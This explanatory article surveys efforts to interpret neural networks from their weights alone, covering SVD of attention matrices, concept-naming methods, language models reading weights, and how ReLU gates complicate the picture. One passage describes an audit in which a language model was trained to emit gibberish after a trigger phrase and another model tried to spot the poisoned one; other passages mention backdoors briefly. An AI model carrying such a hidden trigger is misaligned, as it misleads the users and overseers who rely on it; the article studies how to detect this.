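# Can a neural network's mechanisms be read from its weights without reference to data?

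## What does it mean to read a mechanism from weights?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most of its methods involve running the network on example inputs and studying the intermediate values it computes. A smaller body of work starts from the network's weights, the numbers that determine what function it computes, and some of that work uses no example inputs. Researchers disagree about how much they can establish from the weights without example inputs. Some of the disagreement is substantive, and some arises because they use the term "data-free" for several different claims.

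### Weights, activations and data

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights (also known as parameters) and then usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the result. One common rule, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero, so it acts as a gate that passes or blocks a signal depending on the input. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

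The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In gradient descent, the standard procedure, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The examples come from a data distribution, which is the set of inputs used to train or study the network, together with how often each one occurs. Inputs that rarely or never occur in the distribution are off-distribution.

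Much of the recent work concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for each possible next token. Most are transformers, networks whose layers pass information through a shared vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as starting with an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers wrote. Because addition is linear, a researcher can multiply the matrix through which one layer writes, W_out, by the matrix through which a later layer reads, W_in. The entries of the product W_in W_out, called virtual weights, give the direct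 linear effect of one component on another, even when many layers lie between them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) built a very small network by commercial standards for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. It is a transformer with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 numbers per position and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it for 11,933 steps on roughly 98 million tokens of English text and computer code, and the loss fell from 8.93 to about 3.33. They then wrote out all the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, internal features and outputs, which came to about 331 million.

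### Mechanisms, and two ways to explain them

A mechanism is a part of the network's computation with an identifiable function, such as copying an earlier word. For instance, a language model can predict "B" after the sequence "ABABA" using attention heads, which move information between token positions. Some heads find an earlier "A", and others retrieve the token that came after it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this example to illustrate the strict sense of the word, in which a mechanism is a causal function that turns some of the model's variables into others. The paper also identifies three looser uses, the loosest of which covers all interpretability research.

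People who try to split a network's weights into mechanisms tend to assume less about what a mechanism is. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) say they have no strong presuppositions about this, and assume only that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. If it did, they argue, it would have no separable parts to find. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, an earlier paper from an overlapping group (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the idea with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered across several layers, but they can be written as a single direction in the space of all the network's parameters. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while on other inputs that part of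 the weights can be set to zero without affecting the output. A mechanism in this sense is part of the weights, but we identify it by comparing how the network behaves on different inputs.

An explanation built from activations might report that the activation along a certain direction in the residual stream is large whenever the text is French. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, object that such findings describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what effect they have later. A weight-based explanation is supposed to fill that gap by showing which earlier features feed the French direction, and with what sign and strength.

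Weight-based explanations often still need data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) counts the parameter decomposition methods of Braun and colleagues as analyses of weights, but notes that these methods learn their components from data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains single weights in networks whose training forced most weights to zero, and still tests every explanation on inputs. Deleting a weight should hurt the network's predictions on inputs where the weight is supposed to be active, and change nothing where it is supposed to be inactive.

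### From circuits to programs

The hope of reading weights directly took its current form in March 2020, when the online journal Distill began publishing a series of articles called the Circuits thread. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They defined features as directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons), and circuits as sets of features together with the weights that connect them. They wrote, "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights."

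Their best-known case is a neuron that responds to curves in a particular orientation. Each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer feeds into it through a 5×5 grid of weights. When the earlier detector has the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve, and when it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The group then followed this account to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is a strong result for one neuron, but they acknowledged that many smaller weights had no known role and that the evidence did not rule out a rare second kind of image that would also make the neuron fire.

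The reading also relied on information from outside the weights. To see a curve in the 5×5 grid, one must already know that the neurons at both ends detect curves, and the group learned this partly by looking at which photographs excited them. Olah said in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from the same year, that reverse engineering requires understanding the weights, which in turn requires first understanding the neurons. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared weights to the compiled instructions of a program and conceded that "looking at weights in a vacuum isn't very interesting". They used images that strongly excite a neuron in place of the variable names that a compiled program lacks.

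In transformers, one can partly avoid the naming problem. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and only attention heads. In these models, one can multiply the matrices from input token to output token, so both ends of the calculation are words, which need no interpreting. But the researchers left out the MLP layers, the layers of gated neurons that ordinary transformers also contain, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

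Pearce and colleagues observe that methods based on activations dominated the field by 2024. Some researchers still held the older hope, which Turner, Wu and Batson describe as the ambition "to read a neural network the way we read a computer program", with a description that does not depend on context. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) takes the comparison almost literally. It gives a language model the weights of a network as plain text, without letting it run the network, and asks what the model can work out.

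### What "data-free" can mean

A method is data-free if it runs on the weights alone. *From Weights to Concepts* uses the label this way for its analysis of CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The analysis factors CLIP's weight matrices, whereas activation-based methods need a large image collection such as ImageNet. The results of a data-free method are not necessarily input-independent (true for every possible input), nor do they necessarily identify the parts of the network that matter, though a reader may take the label to imply either.

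We can tell from the weights of the network y = 5x₁ + x₂, without any data, that raising x₁ by one raises y by five for every input. But if x₁ is 0 in every example in the data, x₂ is the more important input on that data despite its smaller weight, because y always equals x₂. Changing the 5 to 500 or deleting it would change none of these outputs, while deleting the weight of 1 on x₂ would make them all zero.

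Deleting the weight w on an input x changes the output by wx, so the average squared change is w² × E[x²], where E[x²] is the average of x² over the data. The weights give w², but computing E[x²] requires the data. For x₁ the product is 25 × 0 = 0. If x₁ varied and were typically a fifth the size of x₂, the two weights would matter equally by this measure.

Statisticians know the problem well from linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs, just as this network does. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, point out that one can read the size of a weight as a measure of importance when the inputs are normalized, that is, rescaled so that each has an average of zero and the same spread. The rescaling uses the data. (For an x₁ that is always 0 it is not even possible, since there is no spread to divide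 by.)

Normalizing is not enough when inputs are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Then 5x₁ + x₂, 3x₁ + 3x₂ and 100x₁ − 94x₂ all give the same output on the data, 6x₂, despite their very different weights. Sharma and colleagues show that this happens in practice. In data on 21,263 superconducting materials, each with 81 features, and in simulations of glass-forming liquids, the fitted weights can swing between positive and negative across features that are physically almost the same. Their concern is what the weights reveal about physics rather than about the model. The formula 100x₁ − 94x₂ describes the model exactly, but it is a poor guide to what the model does on its data, where the two large terms nearly cancel.

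A data-free method can also give a false result. For example, a network that passes x through one ReLU and −x through another, then adds the two outputs, computes the absolute value of x. Someone who ignores the ReLUs and adds up the products of the weights along each path gets 1 − 1 = 0 and concludes that x has no effect, even though the output is nonzero for every x except zero.

A researcher may also notice a pattern by running the network on examples, then prove that it holds for every input. Using data to find a claim does not limit the inputs that the claim covers. Olah and colleagues had something like this in mind in 2020 when they remarked that, for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning.

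### Two positions

One reason to want a description that covers every input is that no amount of testing can. Olah (2022) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the volume of the input space grows exponentially with its dimension. Programmers face the same difficulty and get around it by reading the code, which is finite. A network's parameters are finite too. Explaining only realistic inputs, an approach Olah reports having once been quite invested in, doesn't remove the difficulty, because realistic inputs are also enormously varied. In almost any photograph, for example, some arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side.

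There are also practical reasons to read mechanisms from weights. Elhage and colleagues note that developers and users continue to discover capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey write that explanations based on activations make it hard to predict how a network will perform on a distribution other than the one researchers studied. Someone may also have trained in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an ordinary sample of data may never include that trigger. In the small network above, the first input with x₁ = 1 shifts the output by five, which could be predicted from the weight but not from the earlier data.

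The opposing view is that importance depends on both weights and inputs, as the expression w² × E[x²] suggests, so importance can't be read from the weights until one specifies which inputs count. One could make an immense number of true statements about what a large network would do on inputs it never receives, but an unranked list of them would not amount to understanding. Turner, Wu and Batson found that the largest direct weight from the token "IN" in their model raises the probability of "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. They class it as an interference weight, one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour on its data. Even the meaning of a weight seems to depend on what its input represents. For example, whether a weight of 5 on x₁ is a concern depends on whether x₁ is a patient's dose or the day of the week.

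The two positions overlap. Olah, who argues from the size of the input space, also holds in the same essay that one can understand a parameter only after understanding the activations at both of its ends. Much of the disagreement depends on which inputs one expects the network to receive and which failures one worries about. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when asking whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. They also mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to make a network fail, which would give anyone worried about attackers a reason not to ignore them. Olah, Turner and Conerly are not fully convinced that ignoring these weights is safe even for alignment,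 and they suspect that whether one can explain a whole network at once, instead of one input at a time, may depend on whether it is safe.

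## What has been read from weights without running the network?

A network's weights are large tables of numbers, or matrices, without labels. One way to start reading them is to compute the directions along which each matrix acts most strongly. This can be done from the matrix alone with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra. To interpret those directions, researchers have so far always used information from outside the matrix.

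### Ranking directions by strength

SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction u, an output direction v and a non-negative number σ, the singular value. Given an input x, the piece measures how far x extends along u, multiplies that by σ, and outputs that much of v. The full output is

σ₁(u₁·x)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·x)v₂ + …

The input directions are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and so are the output directions. The matrix stretches u₁ the most, u₂ the most among directions orthogonal to u₁, and so on. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the best approximation to the matrix possible with k such pieces, measured by squared error in its entries.

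The calculation uses only the entries of the matrix, so it needs no data. The formula holds for every x, but it doesn't specify which x the network receives or what u and v stand for.

In transformers, researchers usually study the weights of attention heads. One pair of a head's matrices determines which token positions it takes information from. A second pair, multiplied together into the OV (output-value) matrix, determines what information it moves. The OV matrix reads from the residual stream and writes back into it, which helps with interpretation because researchers can associate directions in that stream with words.

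### Naming directions with the model's own vocabulary

Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried this in 2022 on OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. GPT-2's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to produce a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. Millidge and Black multiplied the singular vectors by the same matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens.

Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, separate directions gave words for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, one direction gave words for fire and the opposite direction gave words for ice. The same procedure produced no themes when applied to random matrices.

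They then labelled 40 directions by hand for the matrix that feeds each of the 24 MLP layers, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and the share accepted rose with depth. To cover more models, they had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check the answers. About 70–80% of these directions passed. They warned that this labelling was noisy and probably too generous. In the hand labelling, the top direction was usually meaningless and later ones became less interpretable with rank, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern.

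Deleting a direction tested the reading more directly, though this check does require running the network. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction from its head lowered the probability of that word much more than removing other directions did. Removing the ice direction raised it. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

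This naming uses no dataset, because the matrix that scores tokens is part of the weights. It does rely on outside knowledge of English, since a person or GPT-3 has to recognize what fifteen tokens have in common. A direction whose function can't be expressed as a list of words will look like noise. Millidge and Black suspected that this was why the method failed on the matrices that direct attention, whose function seems to be more grammatical.

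One commenter on their write-up also objected that, decades ago, information retrieval researchers applied SVD to tables of how often each word appears in each document and got directions with clear themes. No network was involved, so a list of related words is weak evidence about how a network processes meaning. Another commenter asked whether applying SVD to networks was new. One of the two authors replied that earlier work had mostly applied it together with input data, and conceded that one generally needs some data to know exactly what a direction represents. Their plans included searching a dataset for the examples that best matched each direction.

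### Strength, frequency and right angles

SVD ranks a direction by how much the matrix would amplify an input along it, however seldom such an input arrives. Because the output directions are orthogonal, the average squared size of the output splits into one term per piece:

σ₁² × E[(u₁·x)²] + σ₂² × E[(u₂·x)²] + …

where E again means the average over the data. Each term has the same form as w² × E[x²] for a single weight, so the top-ranked piece can contribute almost nothing if inputs barely extend along u₁. The SVD ranking is sure to match the ranking by contribution only if inputs vary equally in every direction. One can correct for this by combining the matrix with the activation covariance, a record of how activations vary together over a dataset, but then the method is no longer data-free.

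Millidge and Black partly accepted this. They held that weights describe the transformations a network could apply, but don't show what it does on particular tokens. They thought we could probably still learn about average behaviour from weights, though not necessarily about the extreme behaviour that might matter most for safety. The formula makes even the claim about averages doubtful, because the average depends on E[(u·x)²], which the matrix does not contain. Other weights may contain indirect traces of it. In several heads, the tokens listed for the top direction were simply the most common ones. In one head, they were what Millidge and Black took to be the rarest, including the odd token "GoldMagikarp", which a commenter later confirmed was very rare in training.

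The requirement that directions be orthogonal causes a different problem. A matrix might have two equally strong mechanisms, one that reads direction a and writes to the first output, and one that reads direction b and writes to the second. If a and b are 60 degrees apart, SVD can't return them, because they are not at right angles. It returns a + b and a − b, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71, and neither mechanism reads either of these directions. Someone reading the result would see one strong direction and one weaker one, although the mechanisms are equally strong.

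This problem may be worse in real networks. A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A commenter pointed out that if a model uses 10,000 directions in a residual stream of 768 dimensions, SVD can return at most 768 of them. The authors agreed that SVD would miss the rest, and said they were already trying a method without this limit. They added that they had decomposed the weights, not the activations, and did not expect a weight matrix to be packed in the same way. They suggested that if the network puts similar meanings close together, a singular vector could still be a useful average of several features. They could not rule out that the network really works with mixtures of singular vectors.

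Another commenter noted that when two singular values are equal, SVD determines only the plane containing their directions, not the individual directions, and that near-ties are almost as bad. The authors had a stronger reply to this objection, saying that their original graph had been misleading and that the values were reasonably well spaced within the 64 meaningful directions of a head. That removes the concern about ties but not the one about mixtures.

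### Naming directions from a pool of concepts

*From Weights to Concepts* presents SITH, a method that applies SVD to the OV matrices of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's training pulls pictures and their captions together in a space shared by its image and text encoders, so one can project a singular vector into that space and see which phrases lie near it. The phrases come from ConceptNet 5.5, a public database with about 1.35 million of them.

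Describing a direction by its nearest phrases, as Millidge and Black had done with tokens, can miss part of its meaning. A direction for "a red apple" might be read as "apple" alone. SITH instead rebuilds each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. It picks the closest phrase, then looks for another that fits the part of the direction still unexplained. A second term in the score favours phrases similar to those already chosen. This term makes the phrases more coherent but the sum less accurate, so the user has to decide how to balance the two.

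The paper studies the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions. One head is about colours. The phrases for its strongest output direction include "scarlet reds", those for the second include "royal purple", and those for the third include "prussian blue". Some phrases are much odder, such as "cyanodiethylgold" in a direction for orange.

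The best evidence that these names are meaningful comes from editing the model. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which the background often doesn't match the bird's habitat, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. GPT-5-mini rated each direction's explanation from 1 to 5 for how much it concerned backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular value to zero for every direction rated 3 or more. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the worst group of pictures. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered both figures slightly. TextSpan, an older method that names whole heads from their activations on images, reached 81.8% and 68.0%.

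This edit avoids the problem of frequency because it deletes every direction with the wrong kind of name, whatever its rank. The paper acknowledges the problem in a footnote and explains that a direction's effect also depends on how well the inputs line up with it and on where the head attends. Its other edits had less effect. Rescaling directions to suit a task added at most one percentage point on three image classification tests. Suppressing unsafe concepts raised the rate at which unsafe text queries retrieved a safe match from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the rate for unsafe image queries from 38.9% to 40.4%.

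SITH uses no images to find directions, but it does use some to name them, although the paper describes the method as "fully data-free". CLIP's image and text embeddings sit in separate regions of their shared space. To line them up, SITH subtracts an average image embedding computed over CC12M, a collection of roughly 12 million captioned images. This single average carries far less information than a full set of activations.

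The pool of phrases matters more. The paper argues that a method based on activations can mislabel a head because its image collection lacks some kind of object, but a pool of phrases can have gaps too. Three smaller pools, of 3,498, about 15,000 and about 153,000 entries, all fitted the directions less well. Two of them leave out unsafe content, so SITH could not have used them to name the directions for nudity or violence. For naming, the pool therefore works much like a dataset, because it fixes the possible answers. It is broad and easy to extend, but it carries no information about how often scarlet appears in the images CLIP processes. The edit on bird pictures also needed a person to specify that the background should not count, since that isn't in the weights.

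### Giving the weights to a language model

A language model already knows many concepts, so perhaps it could both read a network's weights and name the concepts it finds there. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, could answer "Breakout" with 99% confidence. Maier (2026) cautioned in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the group's eight experiments rested on three or four correct answers.

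This result held up in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), where Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they were relying on how the weights were arranged. But the prompt also helped a lot, as Goedecke (2026) objected in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. It labels the network's inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and ties each one to a cell of the game's grid. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap on which a person can spot the paddle in Breakout.

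Goworek and colleagues explain that the heatmap works because the weights for a grid cell that was never active during training receive no updates and stay near their small initial values. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared in the training data. They trained a network on Whac-A-Mole for ten million steps, and it used only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six and guessed that the game was a treasure hunt. After a billion steps all nine holes were visible, and Astra named the game in all three runs. It still got the rule the network had learned wrong, because it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to whack them.

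*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as text rounded to three decimals, without naming the dataset or the classes. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the dataset with about 90% confidence. It pointed to a real pattern in the last layer, which separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Most conditions ran only once.

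The most informative test was to renumber the outputs, which doesn't change the network's accuracy. The model found the vehicle group at its new positions, so it was reading the weights. But it still assigned class names in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. In an earlier session with the original numbering, it had written, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

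Results were worse for networks trained on less famous datasets. The language model identified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly identified a green feature that favours output 4, but labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees". For all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, it answered CIFAR-10. The outside information here was the language model's memory of well-known datasets, which was a poor substitute for data because it supplied a confident name whether or not the name applied. However, the test doesn't show that the weights lack the information, since following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be beyond any reader.

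Even in this test, the prompt contained some data. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages recorded during training, and the prompt listed these averages along with the weights. The model inferred from the averages that one set of images had a dark background and sparse strokes, but it mistook the images, which were Japanese characters, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

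Training a model specifically to read weights has been more successful. *Weight Oracles* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on a different small transformer at every step, so that it could not memorize any of them. Accuracy first stalled at 45% because the model relied on a shortcut through the input tokens and did not use the weight matrices. With a revised curriculum, it reached 99.0% on transformers it had not seen. However, the model's task was to simulate each transformer, which is close to running it.

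Goworek and colleagues also tried an audit. They trained one of two 190-million-parameter language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, then gave Astra the weights of both, told it only that one was poisoned, and asked which. When the poisoned data was present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs by finding rare tokens whose embeddings had been trained in one model but not in the other. It never found the trigger, and it needed a clean model for comparison.

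The most complete reading so far is of a Breakout network that Astra wrote directly, without training, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate it into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or any of its layers. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and versions written without any information about the game also matched it. The units that decide the move have weights in the hundreds, so they always switch fully on or off, and the programs agree with the network even on boards that could never occur in the game. Opus 5.5 wrote another Breakout network, in which the corresponding units have weights of only ±3. That network can be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur.

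## Why do nonlinearities make weights hard to read?

A network made only of linear layers would be easy to read. Two such layers compute W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, so they can be replaced by the single matrix W₂W₁, and the same is true of a hundred layers. Each entry of the resulting matrix gives the effect of one input on one output, whatever values the inputs take. We could therefore work out what the network computes without data, though we would still need data to rank the entries by importance. In y = 5x₁ + x₂, for example, x₂ may matter more than x₁ if it varies much more.

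A stack of linear layers can't do anything that one matrix couldn't, so real networks put a nonlinear step between their matrices. Because of that step, we can't simply multiply the matrices together.

### One matrix for each gate pattern

For any particular input x, a row of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix D(x), with a 1 for each open gate and a 0 for each closed one. Two weight matrices with a row of ReLUs between them compute

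W₂ D(x) W₁ x

W₁ and W₂ stay fixed after training, but D(x) changes with the input. Anyone who multiplies W₂ by W₁ without D(x) is assuming that every gate is open.

In the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), both gates receive x with a weight of 1, and the output adds the first and subtracts the second. The −1 inside the second gate is a bias, a constant that moves where the gate opens. As with the absolute-value network, the products of the weights along each path sum to 1 − 1 = 0, yet f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1.

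| Input | First gate | Second gate | Effective weight on x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | closed | closed | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | open | closed | 1 | x |
| x > 1 | open | open | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

The product of the weights is correct when x is above 1, because both gates are open there. If all the data were above 1, f would be constant and zero would be the right summary. If all the data were between 0 and 1, f would copy its input. Which row of the table applies therefore depends on the data, even though the weights determine every row.

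Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argues that gates make standard MLP layers "non-decomposable". Sharkey points out that, in general, we find out which gates are open by passing the input through the layer and comparing the numbers before and after the gates. Explaining the layer this way is circular, because it presupposes the computation that needs explaining. This argument seems too strong for a single gate in the first layer, which opens exactly when w·x + b > 0, a condition we can read from its weights w and bias b. But w·x adds up contributions from every feature in the input, so whether one feature opens the gate depends on all the others. Sharkey proposes using bilinear layers, where the factor that replaces the gates is a linear function of the input.

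### How many patterns there are, and which ones occur

With m gates there are 2^m conceivable patterns, but they are not always all possible. In the example above, no x is both below 0 and above 1, so the first gate is never closed while the second is open, and only three of the four patterns occur. In one layer with a single input, m gates switch at no more than m points, which gives at most m + 1 patterns. With two inputs, each gate switches along a line, and 96 lines can cut a plane into at most 4,657 regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the general rule for one layer. With n inputs and many more gates than inputs, the count is about mⁿ/n!, and once there are at least as many inputs as gates, all 2^m patterns are possible.

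The number of gate patterns can grow much faster with depth than with width. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of the function doubles the number of straight segments. A chain of ten copies uses 20 gates and produces 1,024 segments, each with its own gate pattern, while 20 gates in a single layer would produce at most 21.

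Training doesn't seem to produce networks like this. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for randomly initialized networks under mild conditions, the average number of patterns in a given volume of input space has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. They also trained networks with three layers of 32 gates on MNIST and counted the patterns along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed near the number of gates, 96. Randomizing some of the labels, which forces a network to memorize, raised the count only slightly.

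"Surprisingly few" is relative to the exponential maximum. Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns along lines and across flat slices, and their bound grows with the number of input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than the 96 gates, so for the full input space the bound is just the maximum, 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Listing every pattern is usually infeasible even for networks smaller than those in commercial use. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the count by sampling instead.

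A dataset reaches very few of these patterns, since 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 of them. Some gates may be open on every image, so they could be removed without changing the outputs on that data. Others may never open, so the weights behind them have no effect on those outputs. An explanation of only the patterns in the data can be far shorter than an explanation of all of them, but it may fail when an input opens a new combination of gates. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick found that at initialization the average distance from an input to the nearest switching point shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons. In a large network, even a small change to a familiar input can therefore flip a gate and produce a new combination.

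### Attention, gated units and normalization

Transformers contain other nonlinear steps, and each leaves something that one can read from fixed matrices.

For any two residual stream vectors, an attention head's matrices give a score for how strongly one position would attend to the other, and the OV matrix gives what the head would then move. The amount of attention is harder to predict because the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the shares add up to one. If two tokens have scores of 5 and 0, the first gets 99.3% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 10 reduces the first token's share to 0.7%, although its own score hasn't changed. The weights therefore show which tokens a head scores higher, but how much attention a token gets also depends on the rest of the text.

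Many current language models use gated linear units in place of plain ReLUs. Each neuron has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with the gate vector and applies a smooth nonlinear function, then multiplies the result by the dot product of the stream with the input vector. The neuron scales its output vector by this number and adds it to the stream. The gate can therefore be partly open, and with Swish, a common choice of function, it can be slightly negative.

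*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies the neurons of 12 language models using only the angles between these vectors. A neuron whose input and output vectors point the same way strengthens a direction it detects, which the paper calls enrichment. If the vectors point in opposite ways, the neuron weakens the direction, which the paper calls depletion. In all 12 models, enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion. This pattern was found from weights alone, but the labels describe what a neuron does when its gate is positive. Suppose the gate vector stands for "a verb comes next" and the input and output vectors both stand for the word "review". When the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens whatever signal for "review" is present. When the model weakly predicts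 something other than a verb, the gate turns slightly negative and the same neuron weakens that signal.

Normalization causes less trouble. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it. If the stream doubles in size, each contribution counts for half as much, but the signs and relative sizes of the contributions stay the same. We can therefore still compare two virtual weights into the same component at the same position, but we can't state the absolute effect of either. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues call this step nonlinear "but not very functionally expressive" and expect it to be fairly easy to understand.

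For a single prompt, one can freeze all of these steps at once. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this in open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters by holding the attention shares, the nonlinear part of each gate and the normalizing factors at the values they took on that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, with one matrix for each input token, and it reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions of these matrices correspond to words such as "most", the model's top prediction for the next word, and to words about bridges and local geography.

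We learn little from the accuracy alone, because many matrices can turn any given nonzero input into any given output. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights, but they are valid only for the exact prompt that produced them. With ReLUs, a small enough change to the input usually leaves the gate pattern, and so the matrix, unchanged. Smooth gates and attention shares change with almost any change to the input, so Golden has to compute new matrices for every prompt.

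### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of components. It assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, meaning that each remaining component still works after we remove the ones the input doesn't need. Gates are a reason to doubt this assumption.

A nonlinearity can make the effect of one weight depend on the other inputs. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with one mechanism using x₁ and another using x₂. When x₂ is 0, the neuron responds to x₁ only above 1, but when x₂ is 1, it responds to any positive x₁. If both inputs are 1, the neuron outputs 1, but with the same bias and only one of the two weights, it outputs 0. The neuron's output is therefore not the sum of the outputs produced by each weight separately, even though its weights are the sum of the two parts. For inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron is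 an AND gate, so its two weights seem to belong to one mechanism. But each neuron in a large network receives many inputs, and if all of them shift one another's thresholds, the same reasoning would merge a whole layer into one mechanism.

If we write one piece of a weight matrix for each feature, the pieces may not sum to the original matrix. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and the network uses them to store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If each piece copies its feature's direction at full strength, the three pieces sum to one and a half times the original matrix. This isn't necessarily a problem for parameter decomposition, because the layer treats all three features alike, so copying them can be a single mechanism. A network can therefore have more features than mechanisms.

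The main argument that mechanisms can add up comes from theoretical work on computation in superposition, in which a network performs more computations than it has neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, show how to pack many small circuits into a larger network whose layers are too narrow to give each circuit its own neurons. Their paper corrects the error calculations in the 2024 post *Circuits in Superposition*. They spread each circuit neuron over several network neurons, and any two circuit neurons share at most one network neuron. Each weight matrix after the first layer is, by construction, the sum of one matrix per circuit.

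Linsefors and Bushnaq also write the ReLUs as a diagonal matrix that depends on the input, which lets them isolate the error caused when interference opens or closes gates. They find this error negligible in their construction. The largest error is noise that passes from one layer to the next. Their calculation assumes that only a few circuits are active at once and that small amounts of noise do not affect inactive circuits, so it answers the threshold objection only for networks that meet those conditions.

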